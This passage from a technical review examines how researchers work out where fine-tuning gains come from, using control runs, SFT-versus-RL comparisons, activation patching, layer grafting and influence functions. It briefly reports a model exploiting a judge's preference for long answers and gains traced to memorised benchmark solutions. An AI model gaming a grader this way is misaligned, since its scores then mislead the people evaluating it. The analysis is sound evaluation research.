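The full training gains 12 points. If we add the format first, it contributes 6 points (from 40 to 46) and the skill content contributes the other 6. If we add the skill content first, it contributes 4 points and the format contributes 8. Together, the two ingredients add 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects:

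interaction = 52 − 46 − 44 + 40 = 2

An interaction like this could arise because a newly solved problem raises the score only if the grader can read the answer.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order:

format = (6 + 8)/2 = 7

skill = (4 + 6)/2 = 5

This splits the interaction equally, so the shares add up to 12, but the four scores don't require an equal split. Format's share is 50% if format is added first, 67% if it is added last and 58% by the Shapley average, so anyone who reports a share needs to state the convention. The usual control run removes one ingredient from the full training. Removing format lowers the score by 8 points and removing skill lowers it by 6, which add up to 14 because both figures include the interaction.

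The interaction is negative when the model learns the same thing from two ingredients. If either of two datasets is enough by itself to produce the full gain, removing just one of them doesn't reduce it. A researcher who removed each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because they combine the noise of four runs. If scores vary between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points with one run per combination. Reducing the standard error to 1 point, so that an interaction of 2 points would just reach significance, takes 16 runs per combination, or 64 in all. Each additional ingredient doubles the number of combinations.

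### Keeping the format and removing the reasoning

Researchers used controls of this kind before reasoning models existed. Around 2020, many fine-tuned a language model on one labelled task, called the intermediate task, before fine-tuning it on the task they cared about. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) tested 110 pairs of tasks with the model RoBERTa. It reports that intermediate tasks requiring complex reasoning and inference tended to work best, but that the results did not show which skills were responsible.

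One of the best intermediate tasks was HellaSwag, in which the model reads the start of a scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. A machine had written all the wrong continuations, so a model might recognise them without understanding the scene. In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) tested this with two control tasks. One was HellaSwag with the scenes deleted. For the other, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half and had GPT-2 write three false endings for each.

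Both tasks mainly require telling human text from machine text. Training on either one improved performance on all the target tasks, including a medical and a commonsense one, by amounts comparable to the gains from HellaSwag. Training on just 2,000 examples of the version without scenes produced noticeable gains on three target tasks. Even the model trained on the full HellaSwag seems to have relied partly on the style of the machine text, because when Chang and Lu hid the scenes, it still chose correctly 65.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% with the scenes and 25% for guessing.

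The gains therefore did not depend on commonsense reasoning, but the multiple-choice format alone was not enough to produce them. Chang and Lu made another version of HellaSwag by scrambling the words in the false endings. This version kept the format, yet the best score fell by 0.9 and 3.5 points on two target tasks and did not change on a third. They suggest that a useful intermediate task teaches the model to summarise a passage's meaning for the final decision, which spotting scrambled words doesn't require.

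With scrambled endings, average scores across 36 training set-ups for each pair of tasks rose by 1.4 and 2.8 points on two of the three targets, although the best scores did not rise. Intermediate training can make later training more stable, so fewer runs fail completely. This raises the average without improving the successful runs.

### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Wrong answers may seem to remove the useful content from training data while keeping its form, but models can still learn a good deal from them. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on human solutions, on the large model's solutions with wrong answers, or on its solutions with right answers. The highest test accuracies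 during training were:

| Model and benchmark | Human solutions | Wrong final answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |

The gaps of 11 and 20 points on GSM8K are too large to come from the choice of questions, but the 2-point gaps on MATH-500 could easily be noise. The human solutions are also a weak baseline, because Gemma-2-2B scored the same 17% on MATH-500 without any training when its prompt contained four worked examples.

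Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why the wrong-answer solutions helped. First, a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Six of the ten they inspected had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers had fundamental flaws. Second, the large model's wording is closer than human wording to what the small model would have written. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text, was 0.86 on human solutions to MATH problems and 0.58 on the wrong-answer solutions.

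To test the effect of wording, the researchers had the large model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH-500 from 30% to 37%, more than either set of model-written solutions did. But paraphrasing reduced perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for a 7-point gain. The paraphrases may also have differed in other ways, such as how they laid out the steps.

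The gain depended on correct steps as well as familiar wording. When the large model wrote solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, Gemma-2-2B started with a loss of 0.59, about the same as before, but its score fell to 8%, below the 12% it scored without training or examples in the prompt. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, the same model scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

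Changing only the final answer therefore removes much less than it appears to. To remove the reasoning, a researcher has to corrupt the steps as well. The models in this study were trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to other domains.

### Same training, earlier checkpoint

A researcher can also keep the training fixed and change the model that receives it. *How2Everything* applied one recipe, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. In the test, the model writes step-by-step instructions for 7,000 goals, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker, and a judge model checks them for any mistake that would prevent success. SFT added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint, while the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points after 10% of pretraining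 to 20.3 points at the end.

The researchers read this as evidence against a format effect, because an easily learned format should help early and late checkpoints about equally. SFT helped both about equally, but reinforcement learning did not.

The paper's counts of format errors support this. Before reinforcement learning, the checkpoint at 10% of pretraining gave the wrong number of steps in 6.7% of its answers, compared with 3.4% for the final checkpoint. The final checkpoint's score was only modestly higher at that point, at 21.6% compared with 16.0%, but it gained almost six times as much from the training. Since it had fewer of these errors to fix, they cannot explain a 20-point gain.

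The argument is weaker against subtler format effects. A weak model produces fewer rewarded answers, so it might gain less from reinforcement learning whatever the reward measures. A judge can also prefer a certain style or amount of detail, and a stronger model may learn that preference more easily.

Length is one such preference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without controlling length, its answers grew to 1.53 times the length of the reference answers and its score rose from 38.5% to 67.0%. When they also rewarded answers for staying close to the reference length, the score rose only to 48.6%, so controlling length removed about 18 of the 28.5 points gained. Some of those 18 points may have been real improvement, because a longer answer can include a temperature or waiting time that a shorter one leaves out. Two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave the length-controlled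 model higher scores after training, but by 8.8 and 8.0 points, compared with 10.1 from the judge used in training.

Another experiment restricted the training to one topic. According to the paper, gains from format should carry over to other topics, largely regardless of which topics the training covers. Training Qwen3-8B on science alone produced a gain of 9.4 points across all 14 topics, nearly as much as the 10.1 points from training on all of them. On cooking questions, training on science added 7.5 points and training on cooking added 8.1. By that criterion, this looks like a format effect, but a general skill, such as including every necessary quantity, would carry over in the same way. Training on cooking alone produced a gain of only 5.6 points overall, so the choice of topic mattered.

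Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a simple format effect explains the whole gain. They do not distinguish a better general ability to write instructions from a better fit to what judges like. What the models learned also had little effect on other tasks. Across 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, the three models' average gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points.

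### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Control runs have also changed how researchers interpret a widely cited comparison of the two main kinds of fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and relative directions, such as "left" and "right", in the test.

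| Test with changed rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Both tests change the instructions for a familiar task, so they measure a narrower kind of generalisation than transfer from mathematics to medicine. The reinforcement learning also started from a model already trained with some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the model's output format.

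**Frozen prompts.** Lin, Sang and colleagues (October 2025) proposed in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the SFT models had kept their skill but stopped reading the instructions. Every training prompt had stated the same rules, so the models could ignore them. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one test, the prompt asked for numbered commands, but the grader still accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model could pass only if it still knew how to solve the puzzle and ignored the new instructions.

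They then trained models on varied prompts, which gave the four commands new random names in each Sokoban example and changed the values of the face cards in the card game. They also tried adding written reasoning to the training answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Numbered commands requested, old words accepted | Cards, face values 11 to 13 |
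|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 0% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 86% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 0% | 80% |

The 93% shows that the model could still solve the puzzles while failing every test with numbered commands. Varying the prompts fixed that failure. The four SFT rows form a real example of the two-by-two design. With numbered commands, varied prompts add 89 points without reasoning but only 18 with it. The interaction is −71 points because either varied prompts or reasoning alone almost solves the problem.

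Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts resolve the instruction-following failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but their own card-game results do not support this. When face cards counted as 11 to 13, as in the original test, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7%. Those values never appeared in training, so the test required new arithmetic as well as attention to the rules. Only the models trained with reasoning did well, and their SFT imitated reasoning examples from another Qwen model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on each task.

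**Training time and reasoning.** *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) examined transfer between subjects by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, scores outside mathematics had risen little or fallen, as Huan and colleagues had found for SFT. With eight passes, many of these scores fell at first and then rose above the base model's. Answers were often longest when scores were lowest, so some of the early drop may have come from answers that reached the length limit before they were finished.

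The number of training steps was not the only cause of the gain. With the same number of steps and the same batch size, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while training on 20,000 examples once gave 46.8%. A control run that stops early can therefore miss transfer that would have appeared later.

Ren and colleagues then removed the reasoning traces from the mathematics answers, leaving short explanations. In a separate run, they kept long traces but replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown.

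| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME'24 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% |

Removing the traces eliminated 15.0 of the 19.2 points gained on GPQA, but only 5.3 of the 12.6 gained on MMLU-Pro. The Countdown run kept almost half of the GPQA gain, so that part did not require varied mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that habits such as checking and backtracking carried over. But removing the traces also makes the training answers much shorter, so this control cannot separate the effect of those habits from the effect of writing more.

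The same control gave a very different result for InternLM2.5-20B, which rose from 20.9% to 41.4% on GPQA with traces and to 35.7% without them. The traces therefore account for about 28% of its gain, compared with 78% for Qwen. GPQA questions have four options, so InternLM started below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its original answers were probably unreadable, and it could have learned to answer in a usable form from even short explanations.

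**Amount of data.** In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that SFT usually trains on one correct answer per question, while reinforcement learning trains on several attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one answer per question gained less.

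The researchers then matched the amounts of data. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results, to match the total number of attempts, brought SFT level with reinforcement learning or slightly ahead of it. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that models can learn from failed solutions. Hou and colleagues also controlled for the extra computation, and the result supported their conclusion that the data mattered. They think larger datasets help by including more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

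Answer format may explain part of these results too. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A model trained by SFT on one answer per question from the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%, and a score of 1.1% almost certainly means the grader could not parse most of the answers. MMLU-Pro and two other tasks account for about 8 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average. More SFT data may have closed the gap partly by teaching the model to answer in a format the grader could parse. The researchers could check this by regrading the stored answers.

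The original claim describes narrow SFT data well, especially data with one fixed prompt and no written reasoning, but it does not hold for SFT in general. These studies also do not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues' reasoning examples and Hou and colleagues' best mixture both relied on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which produced 90% of the answers in Hou and colleagues' mixture.

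### When the control run has a bug

A gain can also come from a mistake in the control run. Several recent methods blend SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and their developers reported better results than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two software bugs that weakened the SFT runs used for comparison.

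To save memory, training programs often split a batch of examples into smaller parts, add up the updates from each part, and then change the model once. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the update from the first part when a common memory-saving option was on. In the other bug, some training programs averaged errors within each part and then across parts, so in a batch split into parts of 100 and 900 tokens, each token in the short part counted nine times as much as one in the long part. The blended methods ran on software that did not use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug affected only the baselines they were compared with.

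The researchers fixed each bug separately and then both together. Average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, with three training seeds each, were:

| | Averaging bug present | Averaging bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed bug present | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 | 54.0 |

The order of the two fixes hardly matters here. Fixing the DeepSpeed bug adds 5.1 points if done first and 4.9 if done second, while fixing the averaging adds 0.8 or 0.6. The interaction of −0.2 is well within the noise. On MMLU-Pro, the only one of the six benchmarks outside mathematics, the two fixes together raised the score from 43.8% to 49.8%.

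One blended method, SRFT, had a different problem. Its developers trained the SFT comparison model with a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times lower than the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues used the other papers' settings, SRFT's lead over SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With the SFT stage corrected, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best of the blended methods. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 43.7% and 21.5%. The result is less clear on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, where SRFT's reported average of 62.5% was higher than the corrected pipeline's 59.9%. Corrected SFT alone averaged 52.4% on these, below all five blended methods. It scored 24.6% on GPQA, about the same as guessing, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 40.6%. A rise from that level could easily be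 a format effect, so the corrected pipeline's gain on this untrained benchmark needs the same checks as the other methods' gains.

Neither bug stopped the training or produced an obviously bad model, which helps explain why several research groups missed them. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their repairs by retraining the SFT model with an independently written program. The resulting model scored 53.8, compared with 54.0 for the model trained with the repaired code. They acknowledge that blended training might still improve a model that has already had proper SFT, which none of the papers had tested.

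## Can the inside of the model, or its training data, show where the gain came from?

Control runs require more training, but researchers can also compare the two models they already have to look for the part that changed, or estimate from the finished model which training examples mattered most.

A language model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the internal state, for every token. A token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens, and the model uses the last token's state after the final layer to choose the next token. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights that compute these states but not the layout of the network, so a part of the fine-tuned model can replace the matching part of the base model.

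### Four interventions

Activation patching copies internal states from one model into the other while both read the same prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store its internal states at one layer.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the base model's states at chosen tokens, such as those of the question, with the stored ones.
4. Let the base model's remaining layers finish the answer, and score it.

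The share of the gain that the patch transfers is

(patched score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

Stitching builds a model from the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other. Grafting copies the weights of a block of neighbouring layers from one model into another with the same layout. The modified model then answers questions without further training.

Steering needs only one model. The researcher averages the internal states for two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and subtracts one average from the other. If the model's answers depend on the distinction, adding a multiple of this difference to its internal state should shift them. To count as evidence, the shift has to be larger than the shift from adding random vectors of the same length.

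If copying a part of the fine-tuned model into the base model raises the base model's score, that part is sufficient for at least some of the gain. If putting the base model's version of the part into the fine-tuned model lowers the score, the part is necessary in the fine-tuned model. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied six layers from a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into the general version it came from. The general model's score on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. But when they put the general model's six layers into the medical model, its score did not fall, probably because other layers had learned much of the same thing.

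The swap shows where the change is but not what kind of change it is, so neither result shows that the part contains a general skill. For example, if the grader reads only boxed answers, a block of layers that makes a model box its answer would also transfer a gain.

### Information that the model has but does not use

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns this into an answer. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Laubrock also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the models' internal states.

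The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median sensitivity (d') of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and some ordered the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The average decline was similar with other prompts, but sensitivity fell with all three prompts in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

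A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes on the chat messages, so the information was easy to find in the texts themselves. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the model has a special ability.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly from every base model, but some of the models answered badly:

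| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |

The figures are d' values, and 4.54 is the highest the test could measure. SFT corrected the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, although both models already had the information before SFT. From the scores alone, a researcher might conclude that these models had learned to understand negation. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, so practice with the task is a plausible cause of the improvement. Laubrock found no requests to judge authorship in that data.

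Patching located the repair in different places in the two models. On a subset of 100 pairs of statements, OLMo 2 had a d' of 0.34 before SFT and 3.09 after it. Copying only the states of the statement's tokens at layer 12 from the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's d' to 2.59, recovering 82% of the gain. In Apertus, the same kind of patch never recovered more than 23%, and most of the repair appeared at the tokens after the statement. By the middle of the network, the tokens after the statement carried the repair in both models. These tokens had already collected information from the statement in lower layers, so this result shows where the difference was at that depth but not which computation produced it.

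Stitched models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d' of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. The stitched model had a d' of 0.73 with only the first layer from the SFT version, and −0.50 with the first eight. A researcher who tried only one of these combinations could have misjudged what the early layers do.

### Two thousand labels

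Laubrock then changed the training data directly. Every run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Most runs added about 2,000 judgments of German news texts, with labels that were correct, random or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. Another version added questions about the topics of the same texts. The table gives the average d' over three seeds:

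| Added judgments | Unseen news from the same source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Short chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Questions about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels improved judgments of textbook summaries, a genre absent from the added judgments, and of newspaper articles written by a different AI. Training on random labels or on another question did not, so the gain did not come from the answer format alone. But training on correct labels also made judgments of chat messages worse than chance. In some of the base models, probes trained on news had also tended to mistake AI chats for human ones and human chats for AI ones, because features that mark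 AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

The labels therefore taught the model which features to treat as signs of AI writing. If Laubrock had tested only the textbook summaries, the result would have looked like a general ability to detect AI text. The experiment used one base model and trained only a small adapter. It also did not reproduce the decline from OLMo 2's official SFT, so that decline may have another cause.

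### Tracing gains to memorised answers

Researchers have used similar methods in the dispute over random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with random and other spurious rewards. They argue that the training activates a circuit that retrieves memorised solutions, and that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval while later layers adapt to it.

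When the researchers patched states from the trained model into the base model, accuracy stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Accuracy was also high when they patched earlier layers, so the patching alone does not single out layers 18 to 20. Llama showed no such pattern, but it had gained almost nothing from the training, so a patch had little to restore.

More direct evidence comes from resetting some of the trained model's feed-forward weights (the part of each layer that processes each token separately) to their earlier values. The researchers tested this on questions they classed as leaked:

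| Model | "Leaked" MATH-500 questions | "Leaked" Minerva Math questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. These layers therefore seem necessary for part of the gain, but they were not sufficient to produce it. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on the Minerva questions, slightly below the base model.

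The larger problem is that they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model got right because it had started to write readable answers, or by luck. It assumes that memorisation caused the improvement, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

The table supports this concern. The base model should have failed all of these questions, but it got 78% of the MATH-500 ones right. It must often be able to solve many of them, even though it missed them under the conditions used for selection. The trained model's score has the opposite bias because the researchers chose questions that it had answered correctly, so almost any disturbance to the network would be likely to lower its score. The comparison questions, which the model had answered correctly both before and after training, were probably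 easier and so less sensitive to damage.

Minerva Math is also a doubtful example of contamination. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test, the model could recite almost none of the Minerva Math problems, unlike those in MATH-500. Yet resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered the score more on Minerva Math than on MATH-500, so these layers may do something besides retrieving memorised answers.

Yan and colleagues did have evidence that was not based only on the selection rule. Given the beginnings of the MATH-500 questions it had improved on, the model completed them better after training than before. It showed no clear improvement on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. On MATH-500, it also predicted the correct answers better but the full text worse. This fits retrieval from memory, although any model that solves more problems is likely to give the correct answers a higher probability.

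They also built a more selective test. A probe at layer 19 scored each prompt for signs of leakage, and the researchers weakened 50 units in that layer only if the score was high. They weakened the units on 79 of the 128 improved MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. By this measure, about 15% of the improved answers depended on the suspected circuit. The probe never triggered the intervention on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025, so the unchanged scores there do not show how weakening the units would affect answers the model had worked out.

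A better version of the experiment would choose the questions before training. Researchers could identify questions that the base model can recite, match them with equally difficult ones that it can't, and compare how resetting the same layers affects each set. A larger drop in performance on the recited questions would be much stronger evidence of memorisation.

### Grafting layers from reasoning models

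Lee and colleagues used grafting to study gains from reasoning training. They worked with six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version. They measured how similar the internal states at different points in each network were to one another. They then found the block of layers, 15% to 35% of the total, where this pattern of similarity differed most between the base and reasoning-trained versions, and copied that block's weights from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one.

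Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on 87 MATH-500 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The 95% intervals exclude zero, but they account only for variation between three rounds of sampled answers, not for the choice of questions or differences between training runs. On the other 413 MATH-500 problems, which the researchers had not used to find the block, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models.

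Copying any block of layers could disturb a model, so the researchers also grafted equally wide blocks from other positions. Blocks that did not overlap the chosen one lowered average accuracy. With those blocks, the models still solved 82.2% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 91.9% with the chosen block. The location of the graft therefore mattered. The receiving models could already follow instructions, so a simple format effect is less likely to explain the gain than it would be with base models.

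Longer answers may also explain the gain, because the grafts made solutions longer on average. To test this, the researchers took five models without grafts and forced them to keep writing until they reached a minimum length, trying two different minimums. On the 87 MATH-500 problems, the graft beat forced continuation at both lengths in three models, but the shorter minimum beat the graft in the other two. On the AIME exams, the graft did better in four models, sometimes even when the forced answers were longer, and the fifth model scored near zero throughout.

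Length alone therefore can't explain most of the AIME gains, but it could explain some of the MATH-500 gains. The control is imperfect because it did not match the length of the grafted models' answers in every comparison, and because a model that has to continue after finishing may write different text from one that takes longer to solve the problem.

The graft transferred only some of the reasoning-trained models' advantages. In five of the six sets, those models beat the instruction-tuned versions by 7.6 to 21.8 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Across all six sets, the grafted models scored between 5.0 points below and 2.8 points above the instruction-tuned versions. The block therefore helped more with mathematics than with recalling facts. Since all of the reasoning tests were mathematical, the results do not show that it held a general reasoning skill.

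The change in the block also accounts for only part of the gain from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the internal pattern was almost final after 12,000 training steps, but AIME scores rose another 13 to 18 points after that.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change a model's internal states even on text unrelated to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or treating false facts about baking as true. The researchers ran each model and its version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, then averaged the difference between the two models' internal states at each of the first five tokens.

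They then steered the fine-tuned model with this difference. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model that had been trained on financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to content shared by all the training examples. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

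A constant shift of this kind could affect scores on untrained benchmarks. For example, training only on mathematics might make a model write in a mathematical style whatever the question. The paper also warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models after ordinary post-training on varied data. A mechanism that researchers find in a model trained only on puzzles may result from the narrow training.

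A difference between two models' internal states also does not by itself explain a gain. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found generally stronger and more varied internal activity after reinforcement learning. To keep the comparison fair, they compared the models only on questions that both had answered correctly, which excluded every question that contributed to the gain.

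### Estimating the effect of one training example

Data attribution looks for the cause in the training data. The most direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and measure the change, but this is rarely practical. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check for just 50 examples on GPT-2 small. It took 2,550 training runs, with 50 seeds for the full dataset and 50 for each removal.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, give the standard formula:

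influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) × (inverse curvature of the training loss) × (gradient of the example's loss)

The gradient of the behaviour shows how a small change in each weight would affect that behaviour, such as the probability of correct answers. The gradient of the example's loss shows which weight changes would make the model predict that example better or worse. The curvature shows how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises when the weights change. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour.

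Suppose a model has a single weight. Raising the weight by one unit improves the behaviour by 2 and reduces the example's loss by 3, and the curvature is 6. The influence is then −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one should reduce the behaviour by about 1/1,000.

Using the formula on a language model requires several approximations. The formula assumes that the change is small and that training has reached a stable minimum. Accuracy has no useful gradient because an answer is either right or wrong, so Kou and colleagues used the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. The full curvature of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so they used EK-FAC, a common approximation that treats the layers as independent, and applied it only to the feed-forward weights. Another method needs less computation because it ignores curvature and only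 checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions.

The scores can also favour superficial similarity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that when researchers calculate influence on a single answer, the highest-scoring examples often share its wording or form. This could make training examples in a benchmark's format look like the source of a skill. They instead calculate influence on a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as harmful intent. A simplified version was about 20 times faster than ordinary influence functions.

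### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to check influence scores. Researchers can compare the scores with the results of removing one example and retraining, or test whether the scores predict how models trained on random subsets of the data will behave. They can also check whether examples known to support a fact rank near the top. Retraining is the better test of a cause, because finding a relevant example is easier than showing that it changed the model.

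Kou and colleagues used influence scores to look for transfer between mathematics and programming. The scores suggested that hard mathematics problems helped with both subjects, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. They therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, then trained again on the same number of examples. They also tried the opposite changes:

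| Model and training data | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recommended changes | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, opposite changes | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, recommended changes | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
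| Qwen2.5-14B, opposite changes | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

The results are weak evidence for the influence scores. The doubling on AIME'24 is three extra questions out of 30, and the programming gains are 1.5 and 0.2 points on a 400-question test. The opposite changes also raised three of the four AIME scores. The researchers changed both subjects at once, so the retraining can't show that mathematics improved programming. Both subjects were also in the training data, so the experiment didn't test an untrained subject. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics often lowered programming scores.

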